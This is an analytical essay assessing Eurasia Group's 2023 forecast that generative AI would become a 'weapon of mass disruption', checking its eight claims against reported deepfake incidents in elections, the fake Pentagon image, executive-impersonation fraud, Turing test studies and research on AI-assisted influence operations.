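# Eurasia Group's 2023 "Weapons of Mass Disruption" Forecast on Generative AI

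## What Eurasia Group predicted in January 2023

Eurasia Group is a political risk consultancy that advises investors and companies on how politics may affect their business. The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded it in 1998. Every January the firm publishes Top Risks, a list of the ten political risks it thinks most likely to shape the coming year. Eurasia Group (2023) announced the 2023 edition in a press release on 3 January, naming Bremmer and the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, as co-authors.

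"Weapons of mass disruption" was third on that list, behind Vladimir Putin's Russia and Xi Jinping's China and ahead of inflation and Iran. It was about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from a short instruction. The title came from ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, which Eurasia Group said produced it in under five seconds.

In Big Think's *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked*, Bremmer said the risks are "ranked in terms of impact, imminence, and likelihood". He did not say how much each of the three counts, so third place cannot be read as a probability. An unlikely risk could rank that high if its consequences were severe enough. In a network analysis of the list, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2023) judged the AI risk the most catastrophic of the ten if fully triggered, but Russia the most influential, because it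 was the most likely to set off other risks.

In their overview of the year, Bremmer and Kupchan tied four of the top five risks to one theme, a small group of people who hold great power with nobody to check them. Putin, Xi and Iran's leadership belong to this group, and so do the heads of technology companies. The authors even asked whether the "tech centibillionaire", someone worth more than $100 billion, threatens global stability more than Putin or Xi, and left the answer open. Bremmer (2023), in *Aging autocrats and tech bros*, put the same idea into a title. The firm had been worrying about technology companies for some time: second place on its 2022 list, as GZERO Media's *A look back at "Top Risks 2022"* recounts, went to a "Technopolar world" in which big technology firms disrupt people's lives and do little to help. (GZERO Media is a subsidiary of Eurasia Group.)

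The AI risk doesn't quite fit this theme of concentrated power. Putin can personally decide to escalate a war, but nobody at a technology company decides that a troll in another country will flood an election with fake posts. The forecast depends on the tools reaching "anyone minimally tech-savvy", so the danger comes from power spreading out. The theme applies only to the social media platforms, which a few people control.

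### The argument

Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) predicted that producing convincing text and images, which used to take skill or money, would take only a few sentences of guidance. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that write and converse, had become good enough to produce convincing prose, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion could produce convincing pictures. Eurasia Group expected the volume of content to rise "exponentially", until most citizens could no longer tell fact from fiction. Disinformation, false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, would then flourish, and trust would fall. Social media would make this worse, because the platforms are private, lightly regulated and built to maximise engagement, so they pass on whatever holds attention.

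The first step in the argument is the strongest, since people will make more of something if it becomes nearly free to make. The step from volume to confusion is much weaker. People have limited time to look at screens, so a thousandfold increase in fakes need not mean that anyone sees a thousand times as many. A single fake is also harder to spot when it is more realistic, not when there are more fakes around it, and "Weapons of Mass Disruption" conflates realism with volume.

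The forecast is also ambiguous about where its causal chain ends. People who cannot tell true from false might believe the fakes, or they might stop believing anything. "Disinformation will flourish" suggests the first outcome, while falling trust suggests the second, and each would need its own evidence.

The political precedents in the forecast all predate the new generative AI tools. It names Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Viktor Orbán as politicians who used social media and disinformation to win elections, and cites Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. In his spoken account for Big Think, Bremmer added the riot of 8 January 2023 in Brazil, which he blamed on the algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. The forecast is therefore about how much worse generative AI would make a problem that social media had already created. GZERO Media's *Why is artificial intelligence a geopolitical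 risk?*, an explainer that accompanied the launch, is clearer on this than the forecast itself. It said that bots could not yet meddle in elections on their own, but could help authoritarians and populists do so "better and faster". Its example was the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who had relied on a human troll army on TikTok in 2022 and could have automated it.

The forecast ends with the lack of regulation. Eurasia Group wrote that America's open society had let these technologies "develop and spread without guardrails". That statement about the past is weaker than the claim that AI advances faster than governments can respond. Eurasia Group made the stronger claim a year later in *Ungoverned AI* (2024), which described AI breakthroughs as moving "much faster than governance efforts". Bremmer came close to it in interviews in early 2023. He told Brancaccio and Dang (2023),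 in *Navigating 2023's global risks, from Russia to AI*, that nobody would fundamentally curb the technology companies "unless there's a major crisis", and he repeated the point in February to Warner (2023), in *AI is a 'weapon of mass disruption', Ian Bremmer warns*.

### Eight claims

Eight claims in the forecast are concrete enough to check against evidence of some kind.

1. Models like GPT-3 and the then unreleased GPT-4 "will be able to reliably pass the Turing test". In this test a judge converses by text and must say whether the other party is a person or a machine. The word "reliably" is missing from the summary in the press release, and also from the column that Bremmer (2023), in *The Top 10 Global Risks of 2023*, wrote for *Time*.

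2. Deepfakes, facial recognition and voice synthesis "will render control over one's likeness a relic of the past". A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not. A voice clone is a deepfake that consists of sound alone and imitates a particular person's voice.

3. The flood of content will make it "impossible for most citizens to reliably distinguish fact from fiction".

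4. Trust "will erode further". The authors thought trust was already weak, so a decline in 2023 might only continue an old trend.

5. Political actors will build "low-cost armies of human-like bots" to promote fringe candidates, spread conspiracy theories and stoke polarisation, extremism and even violence. The authors had "no doubt" that this would show in the early stages of the US primary season and in the general elections in Spain and Pakistan.

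6. Russia will step up "newly empowered influence operations targeting NATO countries", with Poland's parliamentary election as the most obvious target. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed campaign, often by a state, to sway opinion in a target population.

7. China will use new technologies to tighten surveillance at home, spread propaganda on social media and intimidate Chinese-language communities abroad, including in Western democracies.

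8. Impostors will impersonate executives and company accounts, setting off scandals and "even stock selloffs". Activists and trolls will fake mass movements of opinion with tweets, product reviews and letters to executives. AI-generated content will also "overwhelm" two kinds of trading: high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, and strategies that trade on public sentiment.

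The claim about Poland is that Russia would try to influence the vote, not that it would succeed. Elsewhere in the same edition, Bremmer and Kupchan expected a liberal, more pro-EU coalition to replace Poland's eurosceptic government that autumn, so they evidently did not think a Russian operation would decide the result.

In early 2021, small investors on the forum Reddit drove up the share price of the video game retailer GameStop by 1,600 per cent. Bremmer asked Warner what would happen if highly credible bots joined the next such episode and brought down a big company.

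### The launch

Kupchan said in the press release that threats to democracy's future "look overrated now". He cited the weakness of the leaders of Russia, China and Iran, the cohesion of the European Union and the calm US midterm elections of 2022. Bremmer opened the *Time* column with almost the same sentence. This view seems to conflict with the third-ranked risk on their own list, a technology that, in their words, threatens "the very political systems that made them possible".

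Bremmer's argument in his launch video could reconcile the two. He argued that rich democracies have institutions that are hard to break, and that the new tools do the most damage to brittle democracies in the developing world. The next day, he said that America exports tools that undermine democracy "where it is weak" (GZERO Media, 2023).

This is only partly convincing. The places the forecast singles out are mostly rich and well established: the United States, Spain, Poland and the rest of NATO. Pakistan is the one clear case of a brittle democracy. None of Kupchan's reasons for optimism involves technology. On the most charitable reading, AI would strain elections and public debate in 2023 without bringing down any major democracy. That position is coherent but much milder than the forecast's prose, and Eurasia Group would have a passage to quote in its favor whichever outcome occurred.

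Early press coverage mostly repeated the claims. CBS News' *Top geopolitical risks for 2023 include Russia, "weapons of mass disruption"* (2023) led with Bremmer's line about "aging dictators and tech bros", and The Hill's *Risk advisory firm unveils top threats of 2023* (2023) quoted the passage on bot armies. *From deepfakes to ChatGPT, misinformation thrives with AI advancements* (2023), by the Canadian broadcaster Global News, focused on the AI risk and looked for supporting evidence. It found Russian activity on Twitter and bots spreading falsehoods about Covid-19, "even without a leg-up from artificial intelligence".

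On MSNBC, Bremmer called 2023 the year when AI "breaks the Turing Test". MediaPost's *The Leading Exporter Of Weapons Of Mass Disruption* (2023), published that same week, restated this more strongly, saying that the technology "has now passed" the test.

### How testable the forecast is

Forecasters who want to score their predictions write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast was right or wrong. Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, includes a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant, who could see the whole future, could say definitively whether the predicted event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test because even perfect knowledge of events does not settle what counts as decline.

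Most of the AI forecast is also too vague to check. Even with a complete record of 2023, including every bot post about the Spanish election, a reader could not determine whether those bots amounted to an army or whether disinformation had "flourished". Bremmer and Kupchan attached no probabilities or thresholds to any of the eight claims.

Bremmer and Kupchan did better than many pundits in other respects. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the usual trick is to say something dramatic while leaving out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. Bremmer and Kupchan named a year, several countries and particular elections. They also wrote "will" almost throughout, where a more cautious forecaster would have written "could". Taken literally, that means they were nearly certain of everything, which they can hardly have believed, and clients can't tell how much to discount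 the predictions.

Eurasia Group called 2023 a "tipping point". People can accept that description without accepting any of the predicted harm, so naming the year makes the forecast less specific than it seems. Two weeks after the launch, GZERO Media and Microsoft built a panel around the phrase at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said there that he also thought 2023 would be an "inflection point" for AI, but he emphasized the good it could do (GZERO Media, 2023).

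Eurasia Group could have made its AI forecast more exact, as it did for other risks. It predicted oil above $100 a barrel before the end of the year and global growth below 2%, and it called the chance of regime collapse in Iran "low". Public trust has no daily market price, but the same edition used Pew and Eurobarometer polls for charts elsewhere, so the forecast could have named a survey and the size of the fall. The oil forecast was specific enough to check, and Bremmer later conceded in *Hold us accountable* that it was the biggest miss of the year, while rating the AI call the one "furthest ahead of the curve".

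Vagueness makes forecasts worse as well as harder to score. Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding numerical probabilities to the broad categories that everyday phrases express consistently reduced their accuracy.

Bremmer and Kupchan were ambivalent about whether they were forecasting. Their closing note says "It's not about prediction", but also promises to come back in December and "see how we've done". The firm's web page, Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2023* (2023), calls the list an "annual forecast", and the headline of the press release calls its contents "predictions".

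Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed a way to interpret a forecast when the forecaster has supplied no criteria. A panel of readers with mixed politics infers in good faith what the words meant. His panel took the economist Larry Summers's statement that risks "tilt heavily" towards low inflation to mean a probability of about 85%, within a range of 70% to 99%. The method works poorly, if at all, for some phrases, such as "distinct possibility", for which readers' estimates could range from 20% to 80%.

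The AI claims can be made testable in the same way. A fair test of the claim about bot armies is whether investigators documented networks of AI-written accounts in the American, Spanish or Pakistani campaigns, and on what scale. The test for Russia is whether generative AI gave its operations against Poland or other NATO members a capability they had lacked. The claim about likeness is a serious prediction if it means that a stranger with ordinary software can make a convincing copy of someone's face or voice without permission, but it is false if it means that nobody keeps any control over either.

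## Reported incidents in elections, companies and markets

The best-documented AI fakes in the elections Eurasia Group named came from political parties and campaign groups, which mostly published them under their own names. These cases are a much better match for the prediction that people would lose control of their likeness than for the prediction about armies of bots.

### The four named contests

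When Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign in April 2023, the Republican National Committee responded the same day with a thirty-second ad depicting war with China and economic collapse in a second Biden term. According to the Council on Foreign Relations post *Artificial intelligence enters political arena*, it was the first national campaign ad to consist entirely of AI images. The committee disclosed its use of AI, and viewers were unlikely to mistake pictures of the future for news.

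A June video from the campaign of Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor who was challenging Donald Trump for the Republican nomination, came closer to what the forecast described. It mixed real footage of Trump with six pictures of him and Anthony Fauci, the former infectious disease official whom many conservatives blamed for pandemic restrictions. Three of the pictures showed the two men hugging or kissing. Matthew Stamm, an engineering professor at Drexel University, did a forensic analysis for Reuters' *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante* and concluded that those three were probably AI-generated. The video carried no label. Trump had also used altered images, but they were mostly obvious jokes, such as one of DeSantis riding a rhinoceros.

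A month later Never Back Down, a group supporting DeSantis, ran an ad in Iowa in which an AI copy of Trump's voice read a social media post he had written but never spoken aloud. The group spent nearly $1 million on the ad, according to The Post Millennial's *DeSantis campaign uses AI-generated Trump voice in political attack ad*. Whatever effect these fakes had, DeSantis finished far behind Trump in Iowa in January 2024 and withdrew.

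Other fakes were more deceptive. One that appeared on Twitter in February 2023 made a leading candidate for mayor of Chicago seem indifferent to police shootings, ABC17 News reported a year later. In January 2024, just before the New Hampshire primary, a political consultant arranged robocalls in which Biden's cloned voice told Democrats not to vote, but Biden still won.

Spain held a general election on 23 July 2023. *Análisis FIMI de la desinformación en las elecciones españolas de 2023* (2025) examines the aims, channels and narratives of disinformation campaigns to damage trust in the electoral system. Pardo Beltrán (2024), in *La influenca de la inteligencia artificial sobre la política actual*, studied how the main parties used AI in the 2023 regional and general elections. People spread false stories about rigged elections long before ChatGPT, so the Spanish disinformation supports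 the forecast only if someone can show that AI was used to write or spread it.

Poland is a better test, because Eurasia Group predicted who would act there. Russia and Belarus targeted the campaign before the vote on 15 October. *How foreign actors targeted Polish information environment ahead of parliamentary elections* (2023), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a phishing attack on members of the governing Law and Justice party and attacks in which more than fifteen Russian hacker groups overloaded Polish websites. A Telegram channel blamed Ukrainian refugees for an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. Polish security services detained two Russians whom they accused of putting up about three hundred recruitment posters for the Wagner mercenary group. An obscure website published a letter, probably forged, in which a mayor reported 6,006 residents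 to prosecutors after an opposition march.

DFRLab did not attribute any of this to AI. It also found that foreign actors had not used fake social media profiles against Poland "at large", although it identified a Telegram channel that claimed to be Polish and may have had Belarusian or Russian operators. Someone may have used a language model to draft a few Telegram posts, which would leave little trace. But posters and forged letters are old techniques. Eurasia Group was right that Poland would be a target and, on this evidence, wrong that new technology would empower Russia's operations.

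In late August 2023, Civic Platform, Poland's main opposition party, released an ad that alternated real clips of the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, with an AI-cloned voice reading leaked emails about quarrels in his coalition. Bialy (2023), in *The third week of election campaign in Poland (23-29 August 2023)*, called it the first use of generative AI in Polish political advertising. Notes from Poland's *Opposition criticised for using AI-generated deepfake voice of PM* (2023) reported that the party admitted the voice was artificial only hours later, after experts had criticized it. Borys Budka, a senior party figure, argued that the ad needed no disclosure because it showed the emails. By election day, Civic Platform had promoted fourteen videos from the leaks, and DFRLab counted more than 24,000 mentions of their hashtag.

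Hackers linked to Russian or Belarusian intelligence had stolen the emails from an aide's account. The government said that some of the leaked material was fabricated but would not say which, so listeners heard Morawiecki's voice speak sentences he may never have written. By using the emails, a pro-EU party also spread material from a foreign operation against Poland to a new audience. The opposition won the election, but no one knows how much the ads helped, since Law and Justice had other troubles, including the "bribes for visas" scandal that Democracy Reporting International describes.

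Pakistan's election was delayed until February 2024. Its best-known voice clone imitated the former prime minister Imran Khan, and his own party made it. In December 2023, while Khan was in prison, the party played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally, based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. For Khan, the technology had the opposite effect to the one Eurasia Group had predicted, because it let him address supporters when the authorities had silenced him. Candidates his party backed won more seats than any other group, but he was already very popular. At the end of 2024, GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* listed Pakistan among the countries where AI had distorted politics, without describing how.

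None of these cases involves bots, although Eurasia Group had "no doubt" that they would appear in the American, Spanish and Pakistani campaigns. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because a bot that writes like an ordinary voter works only while nobody notices it. Any reporter can notice a picture of Trump kissing Fauci, but finding such bots requires researchers to collect posts on a large scale.

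### The fake recording in Slovakia

The election fake that caused the most alarm in 2023 appeared in Slovakia, which the forecast didn't mention. Two days before the country's election on 30 September, a recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. The conversation never happened. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted the recording on Telegram, according to the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*. Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied it, but Slovak law restricts media discussion of the election just before a vote. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

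The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, records that the far-right Republic Movement cloned the voices of Šimečka and the president, Zuzana Čaputová, for two videos attacking LGBTQ people. In another fake recording, Šimečka appeared to confess that he planned to raise the price of beer.

The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated flatly that the vote-buying fake had "swung" the result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake played a key role by galvanising disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative for lack of data.

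The belief that the recording made Šimečka lose the election rests partly on exit polls that showed him ahead. Exit polls record how people have just voted, so they would already include any votes the recording had changed. A gap between an exit poll and the result therefore points to a fault in the poll. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) plausibly suggest in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that the fault arose because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to cooperate with pollsters.

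The size of Fico's lead is another reason to doubt that the recording decided the election. His party finished about five percentage points ahead, or nearly 150,000 votes out of roughly 3 million. For the recording to account for that lead, about 75,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico because of it, or about 150,000 Fico voters would have had to turn out only because of it. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, put the recording's audience in the tens of thousands. Many of those listeners probably supported Fico already, since the recording circulated widely on Telegram channels that favored him.

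Estimates of the other fakes' audiences vary widely. One of the Republic Movement's videos got 50,000 to 60,000 views in the three days before the vote, according to News India Times' *AI voice clones mimic politicians and celebrities, reshaping reality*. Hernández-Echevarría (2024), deputy director of the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, writes in *Inteligencia artificial, elecciones, medios y desinformación* that the beer recording may have reached hundreds of thousands of people, but that nobody knows whether it made Šimečka lose the election.

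De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on what Slovaks already believed. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half accepted false stories about election manipulation. The fake recording about vote-buying matched what many listeners already thought was true. De Nadal and Jančárik still take the recording seriously, because private messaging hides how far such material travels and prominent politicians shared it as if it were genuine.

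Regardless of its effect on the vote, the recording supports the claim about likeness. Tódová was a newspaper journalist, not a head of government, and she said it "sounded like my voice". Nobody has established who made it. Researchers in Slovakia speculated that the Russian government was responsible, but any competent amateur could have made it with commercial software.

### The Pentagon image

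The clearest test of the market prediction came on 22 May 2023, when a picture circulated online of black smoke beside a building, supposedly near the Pentagon. It first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), it then spread on Twitter through the Russian state broadcaster RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection with Bloomberg News. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers. Experts thought the picture was AI-generated, though its origin remained unclear.

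According to DP Tribune's *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter*, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.26% between 10:06 and 10:09 a.m. and was positive again by 10:11. Officials first commented at 10:27, sixteen minutes after prices had recovered, when the local fire department denied the explosion. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) reports that two tweets posted at 10:09 drew more than half a million views over the next few hours, so most of that audience must have seen them after the fall was over.

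Other accounts put the fall at about 0.3%, and Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* notes that government bonds and gold rose briefly, as they do when investors are frightened. So AI content probably did move a market in 2023, as Eurasia Group had forecast. But Eurasia Group had expected it to "overwhelm" high-frequency trading and strategies that trade on public sentiment, and a dip of a few minutes fell far short of that. Pat O'Hare of Briefing.com, in Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*, thought that trading machines had picked up the story but that the fall was small for such grave news. Most of the money in algorithmic trading is in funds that may hold positions for weeks, according to DT Next's *AI*, and their programs would not react to a move that reversed the same day.

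A much cruder hoax had done more damage ten years earlier. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a 71-character message about an attack on the White House. Major indexes lost 1% within minutes, and KQED (2013) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The percentage fall was more than three times that of May 2023, although the hoax used no picture and no generative AI. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) raised concerns about "high-frequency reading", in which computers trade on news faster than anyone can check it. The comparison suggests that a trusted account matters more to traders than a realistic image. In 2023 whoever ran Bloomberg Feed needed only a paid check mark to imitate a trusted news source.

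Fortune (2023) pointed out that a manipulator could still have made money in those few minutes. It also quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst who had argued on the day of the hoax that such fakes could become a growing problem, particularly if they became more convincing.

### Impersonating executives

Criminals were cloning executives' voices before 2023. In 2019 a British energy company lost about €220,000 to a caller who imitated the head of its German parent company. The best-known case came in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

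The fraud against Arup was a serious crime, but it was not the kind of public scandal or stock selloff that Eurasia Group had predicted. Arup is privately owned, so it has no share price. The fraud worked because it happened in private and had to fool only one person who could make payments, whereas thousands of people would look for flaws in a fake statement to investors.

FBI figures suggest that this kind of theft did not need AI. Victims reported losing about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024 to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier and ask for a payment. Overall losses hardly changed in the two years after voice cloning became cheap, but the totals include ordinary email fraud, so they can't show how fast losses from deepfakes grew.

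### The limits of incident reports

These cases cannot show how common AI fakes are, because nobody knows how many other political videos, news pictures or phone calls to compare them with. Reporters and fact-checkers also tend to record the striking cases. Clumsy fakes that nobody shared and very good ones that nobody detected are missing from the record.

Counting incidents can exaggerate their impact. Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries* reports on a study for the Catalan government that covered incidents from 2023 to 2026. A figure like the one in that headline rises whenever a country has its first recorded case, regardless of how many people saw the fake. Summaries can also exaggerate a single case. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an AI-written entry on the Pentagon hoax titled *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers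 Stock Market Crash* (2023). A reader who saw only that entry would not learn that the market fell by about 0.3%.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

By late May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising, had identified $19.7 million of spending on American political ads made or enhanced with AI. The group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) compares this with nearly $2 billion of ad spending in races for Congress and governor, which makes the AI share about 1%.

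The project's list of AI-made ads grew from 33 in May to 164 by early September, with almost $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October it had 220 ads and $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the vote, Deck reported a total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

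Some of this growth may come from better searching, since by September the researchers were looking for AI visuals of any kind as well as deepfakes. They still consider their totals an undercount, because many ads use AI without saying so. Survey evidence also points to a real change in behavior. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI at work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier.

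The spending figure counts an ad that uses an AI-made handshake instead of stock footage the same way as one that fabricates an opponent's words, so it doesn't measure deception. Campaigns now openly fabricate opponents' words too. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more AI ads mocking Talarico, according to PolitiFact.

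Greenwood reports that only 27% of the AI ads on the October list had a disclaimer. In another survey, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Voters may still be misled by ads they disapprove of. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that people may absorb false claims from an ad even when they recognize it as AI-generated.

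The AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms campaign are much closer to the forecast's picture of politicians using AI against their rivals than anything in 2023, though they came three years late and were paid advertising instead of bots. Shortly before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral impact was "yet to be seen". We can't determine that impact from the spending totals, because campaigns often pay for ads that persuade nobody.

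## Measurements and experiments

The Turing test claim is the easiest of the eight to check because researchers ran the test. Eurasia Group wrote that models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 would "reliably" pass it. Later in 2023, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, put a version online that anyone could play.

### The Turing test

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) measured how often judges, called interrogators, took human and machine partners for humans. In each conversation, an interrogator had up to five minutes with a single partner. The study included ELIZA as a baseline, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in the user's messages and fills in stock replies.

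The results depended heavily on the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it starts. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 games with the best prompt, which told it to act like a blunt young person with poor spelling, and in 6% with the worst. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, never did better than 20%, slightly below ELIZA's 22%. Interrogators judged real people human 66% of the time. The 49.7% comes from a revised version of the study. In the first version, posted in October 2023, the best prompt reached 41%.

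One common definition of passing the Turing test is being judged human about 50% of the time, which means interrogators do no better than chance. But interrogators judged real people to be human considerably more often than they did GPT-4, and Jones and Bergen called their result ambiguous.

Jones and Bergen (2024) followed their earlier study with *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, for which they recruited 500 people to play one round each and preregistered their hypotheses. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. OpenAI had released that version of GPT-4 in June 2023, so a model from the year of the forecast could pass this form of the test. GPT-3.5 unexpectedly did better than in the earlier study. This may be because the model was a newer version or because the interrogators had no practice; players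 in the earlier study got better at spotting machines as they played more games.

Turing's original design is harder to pass because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and can compare them directly before picking the person. In earlier studies with this design, interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyzed 1,023 such games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73% of the time when its prompt described an introverted young person who used internet slang. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36%.

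The forecast's "reliably" was wrong for 2023. GPT-4 could pass the easier version of the Turing test with a carefully written prompt, and the first robust pass of the harder version came two years later. But the need for a careful prompt offers little protection against the bot armies that concerned Eurasia Group, since anyone running one would write the personas. Interrogators also know they may be talking to a machine, which people arguing with strangers on social media usually don't consider. GPT-4 was probably good enough in 2023 to pass for a person in a short political exchange.

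### Telling true from false

The forecast's third claim, that most citizens would be unable to tell fact from fiction, conflates mistaking a bot for a person with believing what the bot writes. Someone can do the first without doing the second.

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested whether people could recognize tweets written by GPT-3, one of the models the forecast names, and whether they could recognize false tweets. The 697 participants read tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some written by people and some by GPT-3. Each group contained both true and false tweets. Participants did no better than chance at guessing who had written a tweet, but they recognized as false about 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of those by GPT-3.

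Many people already know the facts about those familiar topics. Readers do much worse with specific claims they have never come across. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, fact-checked thousands of conversations about British policy in which a person or an AI tried to change someone's mind. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. That supports Eurasia Group's worry, but it doesn't show that AI caused the problem, because people may have been just as bad at checking a stranger's statistics before ChatGPT existed.

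Pictures fall somewhere in between. In an online quiz that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab reported on in 2025, about 12,500 people sorted real photographs from AI-generated ones and got 62% right, which is better than guessing but not reliable. Nobody has shown that most citizens lost the ability to tell fact from fiction in 2023, and the GPT-3 experiment is fairly direct evidence that they didn't.

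### How much AI content there was

Fact-checkers' archives provide the best evidence of when AI images became common in false claims. In *AMMeBa*, a study led by Google, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 raters classify the false claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023, despite years of alarm about deepfakes, but then increased quickly. By the autumn, they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits among altered or fabricated images.

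Eurasia Group therefore got the timing right, at least for pictures. But altered and invented images were a minority throughout. The most common trick was still to attach a false claim, such as the wrong place or date, to a picture that was often genuine. This costs nothing and needs no software. It also gets past forensic tools, because the image itself may be genuine.

The rise of AI images also didn't increase the proportion of false claims that relied on images, which kept falling as video grew. People who would have used Photoshop may have switched to AI, so that the new fakes mostly replaced old ones, but the data don't show whether this happened. Fact-checkers can examine only so many claims a week, so if the total number of fakes had grown tenfold, the proportions in their archives might have looked much the same. Their interest also changes. In early 2023 many of them wrote separately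 about the same few AI pictures, such as one of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, but the excitement soon faded. Dufour and colleagues removed such duplicates from their proportions, but they recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact check identified it as such, so they probably missed some.

AI-written text grew faster. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, counted 49 sites filled largely with AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 600 by December. This increase is the closest match in the 2023 record to the "exponential" growth Eurasia Group expected. NewsGuard found many of the sites through chatbot error messages that their owners had published by mistake, so it probably missed sites whose owners were more careful. But most of the sites it found seem to have existed to earn advertising money from clickbait, and the count does not measure how many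 people read them.

### Russia and China

Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, focused *Freedom on the Net 2023* on AI and repression. The report found that people had used generative AI in at least 16 countries to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. It also found that at least 47 governments used commentators to manipulate online discussion, twice as many as a decade earlier. These counts suggest that most governments still relied on people, although the report's coverage ended in May 2023, when the tools were very new.

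China did much of what Eurasia Group predicted. In February 2023 the research company Graphika reported that the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage had used AI-generated newsreaders for an invented channel called Wolf News. The videos were clumsy, and none had more than 300 views. Meta later removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to Spamouflage and said that the operation had struggled to reach anyone outside its own fake accounts. In September Microsoft reported that accounts linked to China had been posting AI-generated images about divisive American subjects such as gun violence, and that real users engaged with them more than with the network's earlier material.

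Beijing also intimidated Chinese communities abroad. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's national police with using fake social media accounts to harass dissidents in the United States. But the scheme, as prosecutors described it, relied on officers posting under invented names. The forecast's claim about China accurately describes what Beijing wanted to do, but among its operations abroad, only the images clearly depended on generative AI.

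Russia's largest known operation in 2023, which researchers call Doppelganger, targeted NATO countries including Germany and France. It mainly copied the design of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* onto lookalike web addresses, which does not require AI. In December, the security company Recorded Future reported that one of the network's fake American news sites probably carried AI-written articles.

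DC Weekly, a much smaller site, provides better evidence of what a language model adds. It posed as a Washington news outlet and had ties to Russia. It mostly copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compares the site before and after the change. The site published more articles afterwards, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

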